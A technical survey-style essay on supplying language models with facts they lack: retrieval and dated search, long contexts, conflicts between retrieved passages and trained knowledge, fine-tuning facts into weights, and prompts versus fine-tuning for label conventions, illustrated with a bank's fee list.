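The questions are also easier for the search than "multi-hop" suggests, because each came from a single 200-token piece of text, so one successful search could often supply all the necessary facts. The result is therefore little evidence about questions that need facts from two distant documents, where the arithmetic above implies the biggest losses.

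Training on plain documents can do better than it did in either experiment. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B on machine-written rewrites of a small collection gave more than 80% of retrieval's gain, and that combining this training with retrieval helped further.

### Facts that keep changing

Both experiments used events that happened once, but a fee changes repeatedly, and the bank may need to know what it was in March as well as what it is today. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark of 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. For example, it lists the world's richest person as Elon Musk on 1 January 2024, Bernard Arnault on 28 January, Jeff Bezos on 5 March, Arnault again on 2 April and Musk again on 8 June.

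Some questions need one dated fact, such as who was richest on a given day. Others need several dates, such as everyone who held the position in 2024. A third group needs facts about several entities, such as which company's rising share price cost Musk the title in September 2025. A further 111 questions ask about events before 2024, and the store holds no facts on those. The plain retrieval system used vector search and gave the model the four best matches. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, was as follows:

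| Method | Before 2024 | One dated fact | Several dates | Several entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| Plain retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Repeated retrieval | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

Plain retrieval handled single facts well but did poorly on the rest. A stronger model helped only a little. With GPT-4o, plain retrieval reached 87%, 50% and 25% on the three kinds of recent question.

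The main problem is that the store contains several statements that were all true at some time and are almost identical apart from the name and the date. Embeddings represent dates poorly, so the search cannot reliably tell January's statement from June's. The limit of four passages makes this worse, because a subject can have as many as seven dated facts. A single query about a share price and a rich person may also miss the fact that links them, in this case that Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle.

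Chronos, which Liu and colleagues designed for this benchmark, addresses the problem by extracting the period that a question asks about and scoring each fact by its date as well as its meaning:

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × exp(−Δ / 180)

Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in question, or zero if the date falls inside it. A fact dated 90 days outside the period loses about 0.10 from its score, and one dated a year outside loses about 0.22. Chronos then arranges the facts by time and entity, and can search again for missing links. When Liu and colleagues replaced the dated search with an ordinary one, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about several entities fell from 71% to 59%. There were only 59 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

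The sharp drop on events before 2024 has a different cause. The retrieval prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts, so it could not use what it already knew. GPT-4o scored 61% on these questions without retrieval and 10% with plain retrieval. Chronos includes a step in which the model adds relevant facts from its own memory, and removing that step cut its score from 64% to 6%. A developer can fix this by changing the instruction, without changing the search.

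For the bank, the simplest protection is to put the fee's effective date in every passage, including those that splitting separates from the page heading. The search can then exclude expired versions unless the customer asks about past fees.

### When the whole source fits in the context

If the bank's price list is three pages long, the program can put all of it in every prompt instead of searching it, so r equals 1. Accuracy then depends on how well the model reads a longer text. With the figures above, including the whole list is better than searching it if the model then answers more than 79.5% of questions correctly.

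Laitenberger and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. On stories and articles of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, supplying the whole text gave 91.2% accuracy, better than any retrieval system they tried. On books averaging 184,000 tokens, which were too long for the model, accuracy rose with the amount of retrieved text up to about 30,000 tokens and then levelled off. Putting the retrieved passages back in their original order also helped. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy was 93.1% with the original order and 87.8% with passages in order of similarity. With a few hundred short passages in the prompt, the original order preserves some of the argument or plot.

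A source can fit in a model's context and still be too long for the model to read well. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) notes that some current models accept between 128,000 and a million tokens, but that errors increase when the needed information is "lost in the middle" of a long context. *UNREAL* (2026) reports results on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words. With 128,000 tokens of text, selecting the relevant parts before answering raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.83%. Selection also made answering cheaper for texts of about 32,000 tokens or more.

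Some collections are too long to fit in a model's context. *CorpusQA* (2026) includes collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens, longer than any model's context when the paper appeared.

A top-k search also fails on questions whose answer depends on the whole collection. "Do any of our price lists contradict each other?" has no single relevant passage. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, point out that finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, while comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950. They trained a 4-billion-weight model separately on 22 tasks and gave it the whole collection in the context each time. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks whose work grows in proportion to the text, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks whose work grows faster, such as finding contradictions.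 A bank that needs such a check might do better with a program that compares the pairs one at a time.

### When the passage contradicts the weights

A retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates this "context-memory" conflict from conflicts between two passages and from inconsistencies within the model's own knowledge. When a fee has changed, the bank wants the model to follow the passage, and current models nearly always do.

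In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the facts were obscure, and the models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence, so following it was often reasonable. But they followed it at least 97% of the time even for the most popular subjects.

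The instruction mattered more than any other factor varied in the study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

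Models resisted false passages more in older experiments, partly because of how researchers made the passages. Jeripity Venkata argues that swapping one name for another in a real passage leaves clues that something is wrong, while a fluent false passage does not. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used swapped names with Llama 3.1 8B. Given one such passage, the model answered from it 49.4% of the time and from memory 33.7%. Given eight, it answered from the passages 73.5% of the time and from memory 17.1%. Several copies of an old price list could therefore influence a model's answer more than one copy would.

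Supplied passages may work less well for facts that change over time, which are the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages persuaded models least on these facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to an entity's data page, but most of his questions were about films and books, whose facts rarely change.

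Deferring to the passage is dangerous when the search returns an outdated or false document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) avoided obscure facts by keeping only 86 questions that every model in their study usually answered correctly. They had a language model write a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mostly adopted the wrong answer, though GPT and Claude did so less often than the rest. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their hidden reasoning than in the answer shown to the user.

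When the researchers embedded such documents in realistic writing tasks, the models flagged almost all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Last year's price list would be among the most plausible, since every figure in it was once correct.

Telling a model to decline when in doubt doesn't solve this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that telling a model to abstain works well when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. Asking the model to report any disagreement with its own knowledge might work better, but Luo and colleagues gave their models no standing instructions, so their study doesn't test this.

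## Missing facts: training them into the weights

A model with the bank's price list in its weights would not need to search for a fee, so it could not retrieve the wrong passage. But in the experiments by Ovadia, Yang and their colleagues, models trained on plain articles answered far fewer questions correctly than models that looked up the same articles.

Part of the explanation is that training on a sentence directly raises only the probability of that sentence's own wording. Training on "A transfer to Norway costs 14 euros" makes the model more likely to continue "A transfer to Norway costs" with "14 euros". It doesn't directly make the model more likely to answer "Norway" to "Where can I send money for 14 euros?", or to answer correctly when a customer asks whether Norway is cheaper than Iceland. Those answers improve only if the change in the weights happens to carry over to them.

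### The reversal curse

The best-known failure to carry over is the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave other facts in both orders, to show the model that facts can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model then answered newly worded questions:

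| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question reversed a statement from training, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same with larger datasets and other model sizes. However, a model can easily reverse a statement that is in its context.

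Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid question. If transfers to six countries cost 14 euros, the reversed question has six correct answers, and the Norway sentence contains only one of them.

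Training can fix the failure, but only if the model practises the reverse direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, which doubles the number of tokens. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 to restore them. The model then correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, against roughly none after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Comparisons of the model's internal states suggest that it stores the two directions separately, although the researchers only looked for simple (linear) links between them.

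Most other facts in this training data appeared in both directions, as in Berglund and colleagues' third set, but ordinary training did not teach the model to reverse the facts that appeared in only one.

### The same information, read or trained in

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two routes on more kinds of inference. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Stanford, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. They used invented names and nonsense words so that earlier knowledge would not help, and scored each test by which of several answers the model gave the highest probability.

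| Training text | Test | Fine-tuning | Text in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented celebrities | Name the person from the description | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choose the correct reversal | Worse than context | Better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Choose the conclusion | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
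| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with a web of properties and relations | Reversals, conclusions from two facts, and categories with only one known fact | Above chance on reversals | Moderately better, but hardly at all on the one-fact categories |

The fine-tuned model did worse on the celebrities than guessing, which would get one answer in four right. It always preferred names it had been trained to produce as answers. It did better at reversals on the 2,200 articles, perhaps because it could use related facts to infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings might use that fact to link eagles with birds, even if it only saw "birds include eagles".

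Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write more training text. One prompt asked for rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. A second gave the model the whole dataset in context and asked for everything that followed from one document. A model trained on these additions handled reversals of the celebrity facts almost as well as one that read the facts in context, and on the 2,200 articles it often did better. The additions contained only what followed from the original text, so the earlier failures after training were not due to missing information. The categories with one known fact stayed hard under every method.

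The nonsense words probably made it harder for the model to use the context. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from context fell significantly. But a smaller Gemini model was worse at drawing some conclusions from context than after plain fine-tuning, so the advantage of context depends partly on the model's size.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Suppose one line of the price list puts Norway in zone 2, and another sets the price of transfers to zone 2 at 14 euros. A model needs both lines to tell a customer what a transfer to Norway costs. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of chain with biomedical and academic facts. Six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, were trained on facts that were new to them until they recalled at least 97% of the single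 facts. They still correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two facts. Larger models did only slightly better. On the biomedical questions, accuracy rose from 7.8% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12.4% for the largest.

Questions asking what two things have in common were much easier, at 77% to 98%, partly because the model had usually practised the answer already.

Dai and colleagues argue that the facts are in the model but in the wrong place. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers copied its internal state for the name in the question from one layer into another. This added no information, but with the best choice of layers it multiplied accuracy on chained questions by 2.2 to 6.2. Asking the models to reason step by step improved accuracy considerably less. The researchers chose the layers using the correct answers, so the copying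 helps diagnose the problem but can't be used as is to fix it. A training method built on the same idea nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on chained questions. The models tested are fairly small and don't reason at length before answering. A current reasoning model might recall the zone first and then the fee.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between reciting a fact and using it. One of their 247 invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A test question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, only the conclusion that it would melt counts as correct. Under lenient grading, an answer that only states when Zorvathine melts also counts. The gap between the two scores is the share of answers in which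 the model states the fact but doesn't apply it.

The researchers taught each fact to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights in two ways. "Repeated statement" training showed the same sentence in two formats. "Varied example" training used 24 different texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in some situation, and a contrast with the ordinary rule. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points above strict accuracy after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points above it after varied examples. Repeating the statements for eight times as many training steps did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that apply the fact. Training on 24 different recall questions and rewordings, with no worked applications, cut the gap to 5.4 points, so the benefit of varied examples did not come only from showing the model the test's conclusions during training.

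The researchers also taught a model twenty facts one after another, as a bank would if it trained the model on each fee change as it came. Strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. The form of the later training mattered more than the form of the earlier training. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact after learning ten later facts by repetition, and 44% to 48% after learning ten from varied examples, however it had learned the original. Among facts that the model trained by repetition had completely forgotten, 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later, so a customer asking about the fee for Norway might be given a newer fee for Japan.

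Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, which may make them harder to learn than a fact such as a fee. Varied examples also changed the weights less than repeating one sentence did, which may explain part of their advantage.

### The form of the question

*From Style to Facts* found that training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* helps explain why by separating learning a fact from learning a form. In the first stage, one model learned 1,000 invented capitals from plain statements, while another learned the same capitals in five forms: statement, label and value, question, dialogue and command. In the second stage, both models learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

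Both models could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a format neither training stage had used, the first model answered 0.0% correctly and the second 97.7%. Quadrupling the second stage's training left the first model at zero. The second stage was identical for both models, so the difference must come from what they had learned before it.

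List recall of the new facts still reached 63.9% even when all the capitals in the early training were wrong, and 90.0% when the early training taught currencies. Showing 5% of the new facts in other request forms raised list recall of the rest to 38%, while rewording 5% as further statements raised it only to 0.3%.

These experiments used small models, mostly one with 410 million weights. A model already trained on many questions and lists should handle the common forms, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights scored about 60% on the list form without special preparation. Still, the finding suggests that a bank could write less training text by using some fees to teach its model the ways customers ask, and stating the other fees plainly. The reversal experiments show that direction doesn't transfer like this, so each fact that customers will ask about in reverse needs its own reversed text.

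How well a model learns a fact also depends on the training task. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the same 126 facts about events of 2024, presented as questions and answers, sentences with blanks, translation exercises or text to convert into a structured format. On newly worded direct questions, the models averaged 48% after question-and-answer training, 32% after filling blanks, 20% after conversion and 17% after translation. Untrained models mostly scored 5% to 10%. A translation exercise puts the fact in the input, so the model can do the exercise without recalling anything. Larger models learned more. After question-and-answer training, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 38% and the 72-billion-weight version scored 72%. Every model found it harder to answer questions that applied a fact in a wider setting. After question-and-answer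 training, the five main models scored 21% to 30% on these questions, compared with 45% to 61% on direct ones.

### Rewriting the source text by machine

Writing 24 versions of every fact by hand is tedious. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of having a language model write them, using 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 questions about them. The model tested was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, whose training had ended in 2022. Its score without help set the lower bound ("closed book"), and its score with the correct article in the context set the upper bound ("open book").

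Training on the articles alone gave a modest gain over the lower bound. Adding machine-written paraphrases helped, and the gain grew steadily as their number rose from 1 to 40 per article. A mixture of four styles worked best: simple enough for a small child, encyclopedic, dense and difficult, and question-and-answer. With many paraphrases, training came within a few points of the upper bound, about level with retrieving the best-matching whole article.

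The question-and-answer text may inflate that result. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and much of the training text, so the two may resemble each other even though no questions overlap. Without the question-and-answer text, the mixture did about as well as simple paraphrasing and came close to the weaker retrieval method, which supplied passages instead of whole articles. Llama 2 itself wrote simple paraphrases as well as GPT-4o did, so the organisation doesn't need a stronger model to prepare them. Accuracy on seven unrelated tasks tended to fall as the training text grew.

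### An early test of commercial services

Most organisations that tried to teach facts to a leading model in 2024 had to use the developer's own fine-tuning service. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested how well this worked with three OpenAI and two Google models. They taught recent news and invented people as new facts, and changed medical guidelines and renamed software functions as updates. Training on each question and answer lasted up to 30 passes. The OpenAI models scored as follows:

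| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: the trained question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News: reworded question | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News: same question, future date | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people: the trained question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people: reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Medical update: the trained question | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medical update: applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
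| Renamed function: the trained question | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed function: used in code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

The row on future dates matters for anyone whose facts expire. The models learned that the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees, and gave the same figure for a game years later. A model trained on this year's fees could likewise give them as next year's. Training on two people's body weights also did not help the models say who was heavier.

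Wu and colleagues' overall averages, 37% on new facts and 19% on updates, include the two Gemini models, which barely memorised the training questions. Without them, the averages are about 60% and 25%. The Gemini result probably reflects the service's default settings or the data more than the models, since Jan and colleagues later got 54% from Gemini 1.5 Flash on direct questions about new facts. All these models are now outdated, but the 2026 experiments on open models show the same difference between the first row of each group and the rest.

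### How much data one fact needs

For recall, this evidence counts mostly against training on poor data, not against training itself. Varied examples nearly closed the gap that O'Neill and colleagues measured, and in the work of Lampinen and colleagues, training on rewritten text often beat putting the information in context. The drawback is the amount of text required.

*User as Engram* (2026) writes facts about individual users into small edits of a model's weights. When a fact was written in one phrasing, the model could answer half of the other phrasings tried. Writing the fact in all five phrasings made every one work, but took five times as many writes. The test covered only four facts, and the second result is not evidence of generalisation, because the phrasings tested were the ones written in. O'Neill and colleagues needed 24 texts per fact to get 46% retention, and Abonizio and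 colleagues still saw gains at 40 versions per article.

The benefit of varied wording also depends on the training set-up. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), models improved over about 20 exposures to the same source text and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, they kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing helped only models with 7 billion weights or more, and it made almost no difference when each training step mixed in a lot of general text, which seems to prevent the same overfitting.

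For a bank with 300 fees, 24 texts per fee come to 7,200 texts. At the 10,000 characters per fact in *From Style to Facts*, the training text is 3 million characters, or about 750,000 tokens at four characters per token. The price list, at 80 characters per fee, takes about 6,000 tokens, which fits in a prompt. The 300 fees also form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, too many to write out every comparison that a customer might ask for. A model reading the list can make the comparison when the question arrives.

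Training on facts can also damage a model's other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from recent technical or biomedical documents. Scores on general tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The models had learned to be brief from training answers that averaged about 30 tokens, and their typical reply to a general instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

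Their remedy is to have the original model answer thousands of general instructions before training, then keep the model close to those answers during training. This reduced the average decline across five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the model learned about as many new facts as without the remedy. Both methods produced only a small gain on the new material, roughly 15 points more correct answers, but the models went through the training pairs just once.

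### When training facts in is worth it

Wu and colleagues give the usual reasons for training facts into the weights: long prompts cost money on every request, contexts are limited, and a model may misuse a passage even when it has the right one. The second reason is weaker for current models with long contexts, and these models follow supplied text almost too readily in the tests with false passages. Jan and colleagues add that a trained model works offline, but so does a search over files on the same device, and 6,000 tokens of prices fit on any phone. Being offline favours training only when the device's model is too small, or has too little memory, to read a passage with each question.

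Training makes most sense for a fixed body of knowledge that people ask about constantly and in predictable ways. The terms of accounts that the bank closed to new customers years ago might qualify. The bank would write the varied texts once and train the original model on all of them together, so that no later fact overwrites an earlier one. It should include general answers in the training data to protect the model's other abilities. It should then test the model with reworded questions, and with questions that reverse a fact, combine several facts or change the date.

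## Dataset-specific mappings: what fine-tuning learns that a prompt misses

No document explains the bank's 77 support codes, so a search can't find an explanation and a model can't memorise one. The same problem arises whenever a model has to reproduce labels that people assigned by hand. The hate-speech category "Incitement to Violence", which Jev interpreted too literally, is an example of how a labelling habit forms.

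### How a label comes to mean more than its name

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts veiled posts by American hate groups into six kinds. Its definition of "Incitement to Violence" covers boasting about the unity and power of one's own group, and praise for known hate groups and ideologies. A post about "white brotherhood" therefore belongs in that category even if it doesn't call for violence.

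This convention is written down, but the definitions leave a good deal open. The six kinds can overlap, even though each post gets only one label. For example, declaring one's own group superior counts as "Inferiority Language" and flaunting its power counts as "Incitement to Violence", and a single post can easily do both. These distinctions were too subtle for crowd workers, so ElSherief and colleagues hired three research assistants, trained them on seven small batches of posts, and resolved disagreements after each batch. The choices made in those sessions shaped the labels, and the published definitions probably include only some of them.

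The three assistants still agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.61 on 150 posts, where 1 is perfect, and 0.55 in a second check halfway through. Each assistant labelled a separate part of the data alone, so a model trained on it learns a mix of their labelling habits.

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) fine-tuned small models on these labels in *SMARTER*. Their best model trained on explanations as well as labels and scored a macro-F1 of 0.60 with 57% of the training data. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all the data without explanations scored 0.67. Jev scored about 0.42 when asked a plain question.

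It is unclear whether Jev had the definition. Nghiem and colleagues put definitions in their prompts, and Šuppa and Kopčan say their questions quote each paper's definitions verbatim. But Šuppa and Kopčan also attribute the error to Jev seeing only the label name. If so, a better prompt might have fixed much of it. If Jev did have the definition, it failed to follow it, which would fit other findings they cite that Jev can follow an option's name over its description.

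### A plain prompt in place of 24 published methods

To measure how often a task needs a specially trained model, Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 at four leading language processing conferences. They chose 24 in which a model picks a label, gives a score or ranks candidates, and replaced each paper's model with Jev while keeping the paper's test data and scoring method.

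Jev receives an input and a question with a fixed set of answers, which can be up to 255 named options, a scale of up to ten levels, or yes and no. Each question was written from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines, without solved examples, and finalized before any test item was run.

Of the 46 English test sets that could be scored this way, Jev matched the published method on 12, meaning it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower. On the median test set it reached 86% of the published score, and it cost about $0.05 per 1,000 items. It matched the published method on 5 of the 6 test sets with two possible labels and on none of the 5 with more than 300 labels.

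The published methods also differed in whether they had learned from the paper's own labels, so that pattern doesn't establish on its own that prompts suffice when there are few labels. Of the 46 test sets, eight had a published method that had not learned from those labels, and Jev matched all eight. On the other 38, where the method had trained on those labels, Jev matched only four, and two of those four methods had used few-shot training.

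All five of Jev's two-label successes were among the eight easier comparisons, and four of them came from one paper on judging whether short answers are true. The sixth two-label test set, on whether life advice from Reddit is safe, had a trained method, which scored 96.5 against Jev's 78.4. This test set has its own convention for "unsafe", which covers a suggestion to copy and paste a news article to get round a subscription. The five test sets with more than 300 labels all had trained methods too.

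The number of labels seems to matter. Jev reached a median of 87% of the published score on test sets with at most ten possible answers and 61% on those with a hundred or more. Plain label names also matter. Jev did better than a few-shot method at sorting abstracts into 53 scientific fields (79.0 against 70.2), and it tied with a fully trained model at labelling the parts of a biomedical abstract, such as methods and results.

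One test set that closely resembles the bank's problem contains 770 customer questions to a bank, which a model must sort into 38 named intents or mark as matching none of them. Jev scored 71.2 and the trained model 83.2. Šuppa and Kopčan had to rebuild this test set, so the comparison is approximate.

### Why the prompt fell short

Jev scored below the published method on 34 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to unstated annotation conventions, 4 to very large or opaque label sets, and 1 to Jev rounding probabilities to two decimals. The other 11 had different or unclear causes.

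A language model drafted these verdicts, and an author checked them and left 27 of the 34 unchanged. The authors marked only 5 of the 18 convention verdicts as high confidence. The method is also slightly circular, because one reason for blaming a convention was that a later, better-scoring prompt stated one. The count of 18 is an informed judgement about where the errors came from.

Other models' results support that judgement. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same questions to similar models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. All three scored below the published method on each of the 17 convention test sets they ran. *When F1 Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern on a political-science dataset about claiming credit. One model wrongly labelled 12 "credit-sharing" documents as "credit-claiming", and a second model gave 8 of those 12 the same wrong label. The first model also wrongly labelled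 another 9 documents as "descriptive", and the second repeated 8 of those errors.

When unrelated models make the same mistakes on the same items, the cause is more likely to be the codebook or the reference labels than a weakness in one model. The bank could use this as a simple check before it trains anything. The check isn't conclusive, since models that learned from similar text may share a misreading. The four models that answered these questions are also all built for quick decisions, and a strong general model with time to reason might infer more from a set of guidelines.

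### What 500 labelled examples add

Šuppa and Kopčan then took 13 of the tasks where the prompt had fallen short and allowed 500 labelled training examples for each, plus a validation set for choosing between versions. They measured each method by how much of Jev's shortfall it removed:

gap closed = (score − plain question) / (published method − plain question)

On the hate-speech posts, a plain question scored 41.9 and the published method 60.0. One set of optimised questions scored 60.4, so it closed 18.5/18.1, or 102%, of the gap. The medians over the 13 tasks were as follows:

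| Method | Labels used | Cost of building it | Median gap closed | Tasks that reached the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of Jev's answers | 400 | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 500 + validation | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 + validation | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 500 + validation | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

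The encoders here are small models such as RoBERTa, with a few hundred million weights. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model with 27 billion weights.

#### Calibration and optimised questions

Calibration changes how the system uses the answers without changing the question. In its simplest form, it fits one number per label and multiplies the label's probability by it. Suppose Jev gives a post a probability of 0.30 for "Incitement to Violence" and 0.45 for "White Grievance". If the fitted numbers are 2 and 1, the values become 0.60 and 0.45, and the system chooses "Incitement to Violence" instead. Calibration alone raised the hate-speech score from 41.9 to 50.3, so almost half of that shortfall came from Jev using some labels too rarely and others too often.

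The optimised questions go further. A language model rewrites the question, and may split it into several or change its type. On 6 of the 13 tasks, the chosen version also shows Jev eight labelled training examples similar to the input, balanced across the labels. A logistic regression then turns Jev's probabilities into the final label:

score for label k = bₖ + Σ wₖⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the probability that Jev gave to answer j, and training fits the offsets bₖ and the weights wₖⱼ to the labelled examples. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. A question with six answers and six labels needs 6 × 6 weights and 6 offsets, or 42 fitted numbers. These can capture a pattern such as "when Jev gives similar probabilities to grievance and incitement, these annotators chose incitement" without the prompt having to state it.

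To find the questions, a language model proposes 20 new versions in each of four rounds, based on the four best versions so far and the worst mistakes. The program scores each version only after fitting the regression to its answers. This search closed about twice as much of the gap as GEPA, an existing prompt optimisation method, did off the shelf.

Little of the gain comes from explaining a convention, as one example shows. The task is to decide which of two events in a news story came first. Under the guidelines, annotators choose a definite order only if they are 80% confident that the writer intended it, and otherwise answer "vague". The original question quoted this rule and scored 54.4. The optimised question omits the rule. It asks when the second event happened relative to the first, describes each option in a short sentence, and relies on the 42 fitted numbers for the rest. It used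 about 40% fewer tokens and scored 62.4.

That agrees with the earlier result that adding the sentences that state a convention to plain questions gained only 2.5 points. Deleting those sentences from the optimised questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant and no worse than deleting the same amount of other text. On the validation posts for hate speech, the original question with its own regression scored 57.0, against 62.4 for the optimised questions, so the fitted numbers probably accounted for most of the improvement on that dataset. The new wording and examples mattered much more on tweets labelled for or against a claim, where the original question scored 64.5 and the optimised questions 79.8.

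#### Fine-tuning on the same labels

LoRA needs no question search. Šuppa and Kopčan trained Qwen3.8-27B at rank 16, over three passes through the data. The scores of a single run on six of the tasks, out of 100 on each paper's own measure, show how much the benefit varies:

| Task | Plain question | Calibration | Optimised questions | Encoder | LoRA | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
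| Kind of veiled hate | 41.9 | 50.3 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Order of two events | 54.3 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Tweet for or against a claim | 60.7 | 62.0 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Reason for an edit to a paper | 66.7 | 68.1 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Whether a statement follows, openly or by implication | 76.8 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Safety of life advice | 78.4 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

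LoRA's lead over the optimised questions is modest in points, though the medians of 72% and 97% make it look large. Over the 13 tasks, LoRA scored 3.7 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 5.1. Its lead was statistically significant on six tasks, and the optimised questions were not significantly ahead on any.

Those two methods also use different models. In a comparison that used the same model for both, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions that the search had found for Jev, and a regression was fitted to its answers. LoRA beat this on all 13 tasks, and significantly on eight. The search had tuned those questions for a different model, which gives LoRA some advantage. Even so, training seems to provide something that neither new wording nor a few fitted numbers can, at least on tasks such as classifying edits, where LoRA scored 81.7 and the untrained model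 scored 71.6.

The encoder and the optimised questions scored about the same. The average difference was 0.4 points, excluding the event-ordering task, where encoder training was unstable.

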